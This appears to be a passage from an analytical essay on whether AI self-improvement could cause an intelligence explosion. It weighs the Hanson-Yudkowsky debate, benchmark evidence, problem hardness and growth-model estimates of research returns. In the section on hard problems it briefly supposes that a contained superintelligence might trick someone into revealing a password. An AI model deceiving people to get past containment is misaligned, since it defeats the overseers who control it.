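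This substitution defeats the objection that "intelligence" has no agreed meaning, but it does not yet solve the problem of scales. If each system designs a successor with 10 per cent more of G, then after fifty generations G is about 117 times its starting value, and it will keep growing without limit. If the same systems are scored by the logarithm of G, their scores rise by equal steps. If they are scored by 1 − 1/G, with the first system at G = 1, their scores approach 1 but never reach it. The word "proportionately" in the first premise therefore has no definite meaning until somebody gives G a unit.

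Research output provides a measurable quantity. Software efficiency is the compute a task used to require divided by the compute it requires now. If an improved method trains an equally good model with half the compute, everyone can agree that efficiency has doubled. Research effort also has a unit, such as the work one human expert does in a year. The quantity r from the previous section compares doublings of efficiency with doublings of research effort, so an estimate of r can be right or wrong. Whether r is high enough is an open factual question. The philosopher David Thorstad, for one, argues against Chalmers that growing difficulty will hold improvement back.

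The translation is imperfect because one has to decide how many human experts an AI system is equivalent to, which is hard if it proves theorems in an afternoon but cannot run a simple experiment without help. Efficiency also means "less compute for the same result", so it is of little use for assessing a new model that does something no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing particular tasks and reporting results separately for each, though they may then get a different r for every task.

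Some versions of the takeoff argument still work after this translation. Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion compares two stretches of time, and Christiano's test uses economic output, so neither needs a scale of intelligence. Good's argument works up to the point where a machine becomes better than us at designing machines, but not as far as the explosion. Claims that a machine will be thousands of times smarter than we are, or that its intelligence will become infinite on some date, do not work unless they specify what is being counted.

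The translated argument has a narrower conclusion than the original. If r is high enough and nothing else gets in the way, we can infer that AI software will become more efficient at an accelerating rate, but not that the resulting system will understand politics, run a factory or outwit a government, because that depends on Chalmers's third premise, the link between G and H. An AI company could have an explosion in research output and end up with a machine that is superb at making machine learning cheaper but only somewhat better than its predecessor at everything else.

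## Whether a system better at mathematics and code would be better at everything

Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued about AI takeoff since the 1990s, expects an explosion in AI research to produce roughly this kind of lopsided machine. In a November 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared AI companies to a country that trains its people mainly in mathematics. The best mathematics students might learn to do the country's most important jobs well, since people good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things easily. But a country that tried to live by selling mathematical advice would stay poor, because the world buys very little of it.

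Hanson asks how many dimensions intelligence has. A generally intelligent system might have learned a few powerful ways of learning that let it pick up almost any task quickly, or it might have a large library of separate skills, each of which took someone work to add. Hanson thinks the second is more likely. He thinks cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same inherited stock of methods faster and more reliably. If he is right, an AI whose abilities in mathematics and programming had exploded would learn other jobs not much faster than before, and would take decades to spread through the economy.

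This bet is less sceptical than it sounds. If clever people owe their advantage to better hardware, better hardware improves all of a mind's skills at once, and a company whose AI already had a broad range of skills could hope for the same effect from more compute. Hanson's argument works best against a company whose AI has few skills beyond mathematics and code.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a mailing list in 1998. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's argument that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would all fit on a short page, and anybody who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anybody else. Since programmers need years of reading and experience, Hanson inferred that progress depends on many small insights.

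Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length on Hanson's blog in late 2008 and on stage in June 2011, according to the guide *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local takeoff, in which one AI project improves itself within weeks or even hours until it can out-think the rest of the world. This would require powerful insights into thinking in general that nobody has yet discovered. Yudkowsky offered several kinds of evidence that such insights exist, and Hanson listed another explanation for each in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias.

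| Yudkowsky's evidence | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others | Clever people marry each other, abilities support one another, or some chemical resource affects the whole brain |
| People make systematic mistakes in reasoning | Every mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the mistakes may do little harm in real choices |
| Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees | Language and free hands let humans accumulate culture, which brings little benefit until there is enough of it |
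| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Many humans cannot either, and we have no reason to think their brains lack a special component |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and no change in the brain |

Hanson added that studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that AI had usually advanced when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more compute. He expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he expected its abilities to come mainly from vast knowledge and a great deal of compute.

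Hanson's favourite example in 2008 was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this reasonable, and pointed out on Overcoming Bias that if clever design matters less than people think, a takeoff driven by clever design is also less plausible. Yudkowsky considered Cyc almost worthless. He suggested replacing all its English words with random strings and seeing what the program could still do, which he thought would be very little.

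A later retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judges that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since today's leading systems don't use it, but that Hanson was right about the importance of compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Hanson was also right that AI projects would converge on similar designs and so find it easy to use each other's improvements. The retrospective puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Some readers disagreed, and one argued that Hanson's view would have ruled out modern AI, because he expected that engineers would have to build each skill separately.

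Neither man's account of the number of dimensions matches what happened. A modern language model does contain an enormous library, as Hanson expected, but a fairly simple and general training procedure extracted it from text that people had already written, without anyone typing it in. This leaves open what happens when a company wants a skill for which there is no such text.

### Strange intelligence

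Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the view that AI advances along a single scale from narrow programs through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that any one way of sorting or weighting the many possible goals and environments is privileged. One scoring rule might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, would give it a very different score. Using human strengths as the standard would also be arbitrary, since humans are good at learning languages and bad at arithmetic.

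Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at the next, in patterns that we do not see in people. Some image-recognition programs work well on a huge range of pictures but fail when somebody alters one in a way no human eye would notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that humans fall for optical illusions, which nobody counts as evidence that we lack general intelligence. They apply the same standard to enthusiasts. We can learn something about a person from a high IQ score because, in humans, the score goes along with other abilities, but it may not in a machine.

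Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument undermines inferences on both sides of the takeoff debate. One is that an AI brilliant at mathematics would be brilliant in general. The other is that an AI that still makes childish mistakes must be far from dangerous, since a strange intelligence could become superhuman at AI research without ever resembling a person. Much depends on whether a machine's abilities rise and fall together, which is a factual question that no definition can settle. If they do, summarising them in a single number loses little information, however arbitrary the weights are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that the loss is large only to the extent that the correlations are weak.

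### What benchmark scores reveal about transfer

AI models' results on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the models that have taken them, using a measure that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The median is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model that does well in one field usually does well in others.

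Part of this correlation comes from models improving over time. Among children aged four to fourteen, those with larger feet tend to know more words because they are older. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that this raises the correlations for benchmarks that cover long periods with few results.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a researcher used principal component analysis to look for what lies behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component gave every major benchmark a positive weight and accounted for about half the variation. The second was only borderline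 significant. It favoured models that were good at working through tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which a colleague immediately recognised as a description of Claude, Anthropic's model series.

The same researcher describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a company that improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay for progress on each. Hanson raised the same question, and it can't be settled by observing that scores rise together. The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use an unusual task that no company had trained for,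 but outsiders rarely know which tasks those are.

Some evidence suggests that the common factor has weakened. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a single component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. One would expect this drop if training on checkable problems mainly improved performance on such problems. However, the later figure comes from four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that it cannot establish a second factor. Other studies have found one, two or three factors, and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement mostly to the choice of models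 and benchmarks.

The split is clearer once humans take the same tests. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single ECI score with four. It does so because most people find certain visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the reverse pattern, and no single scale can put both groups in the right order. At the end of August 2026, the leading models stood as follows:

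| Skill | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, including committees of experts |
| Long tasks on a computer | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above the average person, but below experts |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because nobody had run them on the newest models |

On one chemistry test, human experts scored 43 per cent and the best model scored 81 per cent, but the test rewards breadth of recall, so the higher score does not make the model a better chemist. The data are also very sparse, with results for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker. In four of the ten runs of the statistical model, the best AI systems were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. If recent trends continue, most runs imply that AI will reach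 the experts on those puzzles by spring 2027. AI abilities are uneven, but the unevenness may not last long on tasks for which a test exists.

### Practice, and the data for it

Many valuable skills have no good test. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would prevent a sealed laboratory of AI researchers from producing a superintelligence that is good at everything. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) He reasons that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the material for their models to practise on. The internet is full of programs, which are examples of the work a programming model has to do, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching a chess program with chess commentary instead of games.

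Critics usually reply that better algorithms will learn from less data, but Reed answers that this does not help where there is no relevant data. Simulations would not fill the gap either, because an AI that has never done a job cannot tell whether a simulation of it is realistic. Even in programming, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Some information also does not exist until somebody acts. For example, no one knows what customers will pay for a new product until somebody offers it to them.

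Reed offers an argument rather than an experiment, and it proves less than he claims. A person starting a new job has no record of doing it either, but becomes competent within months by combining general knowledge with a modest amount of feedback. An AI that learned equally well could do the same, and a company running thousands of copies could pool what they learned. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learning method without a wide variety of real problems to try it on, but they would already have that variety in games, programs, scientific data and existing customers' daily requests. His argument does show that learning would take time, because the copies would have to do the jobs, and some kinds of feedback take months to arrive however many copies there are.

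### General methods and narrow skills

The history of AI provides the best evidence for the other side. General methods that could use more compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on experts' knowledge of a field, a pattern the computer scientist Richard Sutton called "the bitter lesson". Specialised programs for translating, summarising and answering questions lost to language models trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. The transformer, designed for language, also worked for images and speech. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* accepts that Sutton was right about the direction but objects that larger models still make unpredictable errors, so businesses still need people to check their output.

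But a method can transfer to a new field without the skill transferring too. Transformers worked for speech as well as text, but engineers still had to train them on recordings, because learning to process written English did not teach a model to process spoken English. The bitter lesson is therefore good evidence that an automated AI researcher would discover methods that work in many fields, but weaker evidence that a single system would master those fields without new data.

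Patel's fast takeoff needs only narrow skill at AI research to start. Writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results may be enough, and these are close to what current models do best. According to Epoch AI's documentation, a highly specialised model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field, so an excellent automated AI researcher might also score low.

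Patel then expects a year of very fast research to produce general ability, but Reed and Hanson disagree. Past progress does not settle the disagreement, because between GPT-3 and GPT-6 companies improved their methods, used more compute and bought data for one field after another, all at the same time. Reed cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who credit much of the gain in efficiency to better data. If they are right, automating the search for better algorithms would improve general ability less than Patel hopes, unless the automated researchers could also obtain the data.

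An intelligence explosion limited to a few fields could still be dangerous. Hanson concedes that one AI far ahead of the others in military and security programming could upset the balance of power, although he thinks this would be much less of a problem if many companies sold similar systems.

### Problems that stay hard

Other sceptics doubt how much this ability would achieve even if it did transfer to everything. Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" Is Not a Technical Term. Hardness Is* that computer science has no theorems about intelligence but many about problems. For a large class of problems, one can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. An example is choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. Nearly all experts believe that no quick method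 works for every case, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, this limits every possible program, however intelligent.

Each item is either in the bag or out of it, so each additional item doubles the number of combinations. With 40 items there are about 1.1 trillion, which a computer that checks a billion a second gets through in 18 minutes. With 100 items it would need about 40 trillion years. Because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same 18 minutes. Even a trillionfold improvement, as large as the one Forethought thinks better software might bring, would add only about forty. Some methods are faster than trying every combination, but in the worst cases the time that all known methods take still grows exponentially with the number of items.

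However, these results concern finding perfect answers in the worst cases, and people rarely face those cases or need a perfect answer. To fill a bag that has a weight limit, a computer can rank the items by value per kilogram and pack them in that order until one does not fit. It then keeps either the packed items or the one that did not fit, whichever is worth more. If every item fits in the bag by itself, the result is always worth at least half as much as the best possible selection, because the packed items and the rejected one together are worth at least as much as that selection. A computer can do this for a million items almost at once, and more careful methods get within 1 per cent of the best value in a reasonable time.

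Adams writes that hard problems will box machines in "just as we find ourselves" boxed in. That is true, but people can do a lot within those limits. Airlines draw up timetables and engineers lay out computer chips without solving the underlying problems perfectly. The theory doesn't imply that human solutions are close to the best achievable ones, so a machine could be far better than us at all such tasks without solving any hard problem exactly. Adams's argument is stronger for cryptography, his own model for containing AI. Cryptographers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case and for which an approximate answer is useless, so even a superintelligence might be unable to break a good cipher, though it might still trick somebody into revealing the password.

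### Chess, and growth that barely accelerates

Diminishing returns might also affect the self-improvement loop directly. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using computer chess as his example. A chess player whose Elo rating is 100 points higher than an opponent's should win 64 per cent of the time. For more than thirty years, the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line, while the computers and algorithms behind them improved exponentially.

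Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. In his model, a machine's intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to log(I). A machine with an intelligence of a million then improves only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice that of a thousand. If growth were proportional to I, it would improve a thousand times as fast. In Felten's model, intelligence after time T is roughly T × log(T). Increasing T from 10 to 100 therefore multiplies intelligence by about 20, and increasing it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 15. Linear growth would multiply it by 10 each time.

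Felten's chess example is a good reply to Good's "unquestionably", but as a forecast it has the same problem of scales as the ECI. If programs gain 40 Elo points a year, their rating rises in a straight line while their odds against a given opponent rise tenfold every decade, and we can't tell from chess which of these corresponds to skill at designing machines. Felten admitted that "we can't know for sure" and claimed only that believers in an explosion had the burden of proof. Estimates of r, the returns to research, are an attempt to meet that burden. His example is also less reassuring for sceptics in one respect, because steady gains in Elo points took chess programs past the world champion, and the programs kept improving.

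### Chaos and slow experiments

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they change the whole outcome. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend a useful forecast by only ten days, for the same reason that a computer a thousand times as fast could pack only ten more items. Extending the forecast by a hundred days would require instruments about 10³⁰ times as accurate, and better reasoning cannot make up for the missing measurements.

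The economist Noah Smith discusses this limit in a July 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, quoting the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think that many important tasks involve an "irreducible error" and that humans are already close to it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Narayanan and Kapoor are surely right that such errors exist, since nobody can expect to predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time. But their claim that humans are near the limit has to be tested one task at a time, and their prediction about elections is a good way to test it.

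An agent can also do well in a world it cannot predict. A sailor does not know when the next gust will come, but reaches the harbour by correcting course after each one. An AI that noticed changes sooner and reacted faster could gain much more control without forecasting far ahead. Speed of this kind helps least where corrections are slow or there is only one chance.

Some knowledge takes time to acquire. To find out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, researchers must wait ten years or discover an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. A superintelligence might choose better drugs to test, run many trials at once and learn more from each. If it needed one two-year trial where people would have needed three in succession, the work would take two years instead of six. That would be a huge improvement for medicine, but a far smaller speed-up than one would expect from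 the amount of thinking the machine could do in that time. The limit matters much less for AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers.

### Why very capable models had changed so little

Smith wrote his essay just after an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years. He was prepared to say that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, had "certainly" arrived, and he wanted to understand why people still drove to work, sat in front of computers and collected their pay. One explanation is that regulation and other frictions hold AI back. Smith considers a more radical one, that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

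Smith takes up a suggestion Chollet made in March 2026, which went further than Chollet's 2017 essay. Chollet compared increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once a ball is nearly round, there is little left to improve. Smith's example is Terence Tao, whom he calls the greatest living mathematician. Smith says that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. AI may surpass Tao at mathematics and never be much better than a thoughtful human at choosing restaurants, because a much better way to choose them may not exist.

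This is plausible for lunch, but tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement, and one that people do badly, such as designing a drug for Alzheimer's disease, may leave a great deal. The ordinariness of July 2026 is weak evidence for diminishing returns, because it fits slow adoption equally well. It also fits Patel's view that AI was still worse than people at almost everything outside a few fields. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to look at places where people already use AI freely and get prompt feedback, and see whether better models had stopped producing better results.

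Smith argues that machines no cleverer than people could still transform production in three ways. Companies can build more of them at will, which they cannot do with workers. Machines could record and combine the thousands of small tricks that employees use without noticing, such as those that make the German firm Zeiss so good at producing mirrors for chipmaking. And they might find patterns too complicated for a human to grasp or explain, as language models seem to have done with language. He calls the result another industrial revolution, though not an explosion of output to infinity.

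The number of machines matters most for a takeoff. Chan and colleagues' argument relies on millions of artificial researchers working at once, and would hold even if none of them were much cleverer than the best humans. Diminishing returns to individual intelligence would therefore make a godlike machine less likely without stopping the self-improvement loop. Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much the extra researchers achieve, which r measures.

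## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may reach the human level. He objects only to the claim about growth, which is that self-improving machines will get smarter at an ever faster rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons for doubt:

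1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and growth this fast, sustained for this long, would be extraordinary.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Researchers are like people fishing in a pond, who catch the easy fish first.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of a program's running time shrinks to nothing and the last tenth cannot shrink at all, the program runs only ten times faster.
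4. Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence rises more slowly than the power of the hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The comparison with transistors has the same weakness as Felten's chess example, because the result depends on the scale used to measure progress. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. He invites anyone who disagrees to name a measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon does, though it measures task length rather than intelligence.

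Thorstad is more persuasive when he argues that believers in a fast takeoff assume a great deal. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so most of them assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population in 1960, and it reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Population growth had accelerated for most of history because more people produced more inventions, which fed more people. It slowed when richer families chose to have fewer children, which the equation left out. A feedback loop between AI and AI research could also fail because of something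 nobody has included in the model.

### What Chalmers and Bostrom offered as evidence

Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which ties skill at designing machines to intelligence, has to hold through successive generations of machines. As evidence, he says a fairly small gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

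Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of the field, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics don't deny that returns were high then. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could talk about design skill throughout, as his own substitution allows, but then it is unclear whether Turing's machines had any, or why the gap in design skill between Turing and the average person should count as small.

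Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to think that improvement would be easy around the human level. Besides the system that absorbs whole libraries, he suggested that engineers who had copied a human brain into a computer could quickly simplify the copy, and that any system could run on more hardware. Thorstad finds these reasons plausible but insufficient. He says that humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, and that it has brought us only limited progress. AI companies have since trained models on a large share of everything people have written, and the models became far more useful without suddenly becoming superintelligent.

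So Thorstad has the stronger argument in both exchanges. But flaws in an argument for fast growth are not evidence that growth will be slow. His case for slow growth relies mainly on the claim that ideas get harder to find.

### Chips, drugs and crops

The best-known study of that claim is by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. One of their cases is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, they found that keeping up this pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

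Thorstad gives figures for two other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. The drug figures probably exaggerate the shortage of ideas, because regulators now require much larger trials. The chip figures are a better measure, because transistors are easy to count and don't need regulatory approval.

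AI research seems to follow the same pattern. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in 2026 that each unit of AI progress has cost more research money than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines will not help, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up, whoever does the research. He is right that they get harder, and as he acknowledges, many who predict an intelligence explosion build this into their models. They disagree with him about what follows. Better AI software can do AI research, whereas a new variety of wheat or a new drug cannot develop the next one. Each discovery in AI software therefore enlarges the workforce that has to make the next.

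### The growth model

To compare the two effects, researchers adapt a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, measured by its efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for wasted effort. Researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers achieve only twice as much. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, once software is twice as good, the next 1 per cent improvement takes twice as much effective effort.

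The condition for an explosion follows in a few steps:

1. Divide both sides by A. The growth rate of software is then c × L^λ ÷ A^β.
2. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. That is what it means for ideas to get harder to find.
3. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A.
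4. Replacing L by A, and absorbing the other constants into c, gives a growth rate of c × A^(λ−β).
5. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, software grows exponentially at a steady rate.

The returns to research, r, are λ ÷ β, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of A also takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Two examples show what this means if the first doubling takes three months:

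| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 7% shorter | 41% longer |
| Time for five doublings (32-fold) | 13 months | 34 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.6 months | 5.7 years |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 22 months | nearly 19 years |

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Human researchers therefore took about seven years to achieve nearly ten doublings of training speed.

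Research keeps getting harder in both examples. After ten doublings in the first, each further percentage gain takes 32 times as much effective effort as at the start. But there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers, and their effective effort, after allowing for duplicated work, is 64 times as great, so software improves at twice its original rate. In the second example, effective effort is 32 times as great, but each gain takes 1,024 times as much of it, so software improves at 1/32 of its original rate.

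Thorstad warns that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. The main reply is that the workforce compounds over the same rounds, so the outcome depends on whether the workforce grows faster than productivity falls. AI researchers may get better as well as more numerous, and in the model, one excellent researcher can count as several ordinary ones.

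Moore's law, Thorstad's prime example, would pass the test. A doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014 adds up to about 21 doublings, while research grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. The ratio gives an r of about 5, so if transistors had been able to do the research, Moore's law would have accelerated. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined computers doing the research that doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the faster computers need one year for the next, then six months, and so on, until their speed becomes infinite after four years. His model leaves out the growing difficulty of the research and the time and money needed to build a chip factory. But the chip data show that research can get much harder and still have returns far above the threshold.

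### Fizzling can be fast

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because the initial pace matters at least as much as r over the first few doublings. If r were exactly 1 and each doubling took three months, ten doublings would take 30 months, only eight months longer than in the accelerating example.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months. They expect the doubling time to fall to perhaps a month or two once AI systems can do all the research, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow with each doubling, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a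 year. If r were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

So to show that returns are too low for a fast takeoff, a sceptic must also argue that full automation would bring only a modest initial speed-up, or that r is well below 1.

### Estimating r from history

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, whether people or machines do the work. Eth and Davidson rely on an analysis by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

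| Field | Central estimate of r | Each software doubling after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Solving systems of logical conditions | 3.5 | 39% shorter than the one before |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 18% shorter |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |

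The values in the last column follow from the model if researchers never duplicate each other's work. Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, because it is closest to modern AI, and reports that a preliminary analysis gave an estimate at least as high for language models. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, and so are the central estimates from Ho and Whitfill that Chan and colleagues use.

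These figures are very uncertain. Headcounts leave out compute, which grew enormously in AI over the same years. If experiments contributed to the progress, total research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true r is lower. But efficiency measures leave out new abilities, such as holding a conversation, which Eth and Davidson consider more important than doing the old tasks with less compute. Counting them would raise r. The estimates also have a selection problem, because people make them for fields that have made progress. One analysis of algorithms in general found that close to half the families had barely become more efficient in decades, at least on large problems.

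Cunningham and colleagues arrive at a lower estimate of r. According to a 2024 study, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, which means that efficiency triples. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also triples each year. This gives an r of 1, which is exactly at the threshold.

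One shouldn't read much into that coincidence, because other studies they cite put the annual efficiency gain anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If effort still tripled, r would be between about 0.4 and 2.1. The growth of effort is uncertain too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent running AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months, so past headcounts may be a poor guide to current effort.

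Better historical data might narrow the range, but experiments would be more informative. Ho and Whitfill call for them in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could, for instance, randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest this, but acknowledge that it would be expensive and propose surveying research managers as a cheaper alternative. The experiment would also help test whether labour can substitute for compute, which is the other condition for an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu.

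### How strong the loop is today

An r above 1 is enough for acceleration only if research effort rises in step with software, and so far people still do much of the research. To find out whether the loop can already sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities:

strength of the loop = r × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software

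If the product of these quantities is above 1, AI progress would accelerate even if companies added no people or compute. The last quantity is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, assuming that better software raises the score as much as an equivalent amount of extra compute. If r is 1, the product reaches 1 when one more ECI point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is roughly 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet the threshold.

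Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies did not consistently find that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, and the strength of the loop is about 0.6.

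Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and saving an engineer's time speeds up research by less than it speeds up the engineer. If the gain is instead the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. This is close to Naam's figure of five to ten times, so much of the gap between the two verdicts could come from how far one trusts people's reports that AI has made them more productive. Naam is also less optimistic because of OpenAI's records of how often its models complete research tasks unaided.

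However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have raised productivity by about 17 per cent, slightly more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim this happened, but they think the gain per point has been rising. For example, they say that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their result is therefore good evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over this period as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the next year.

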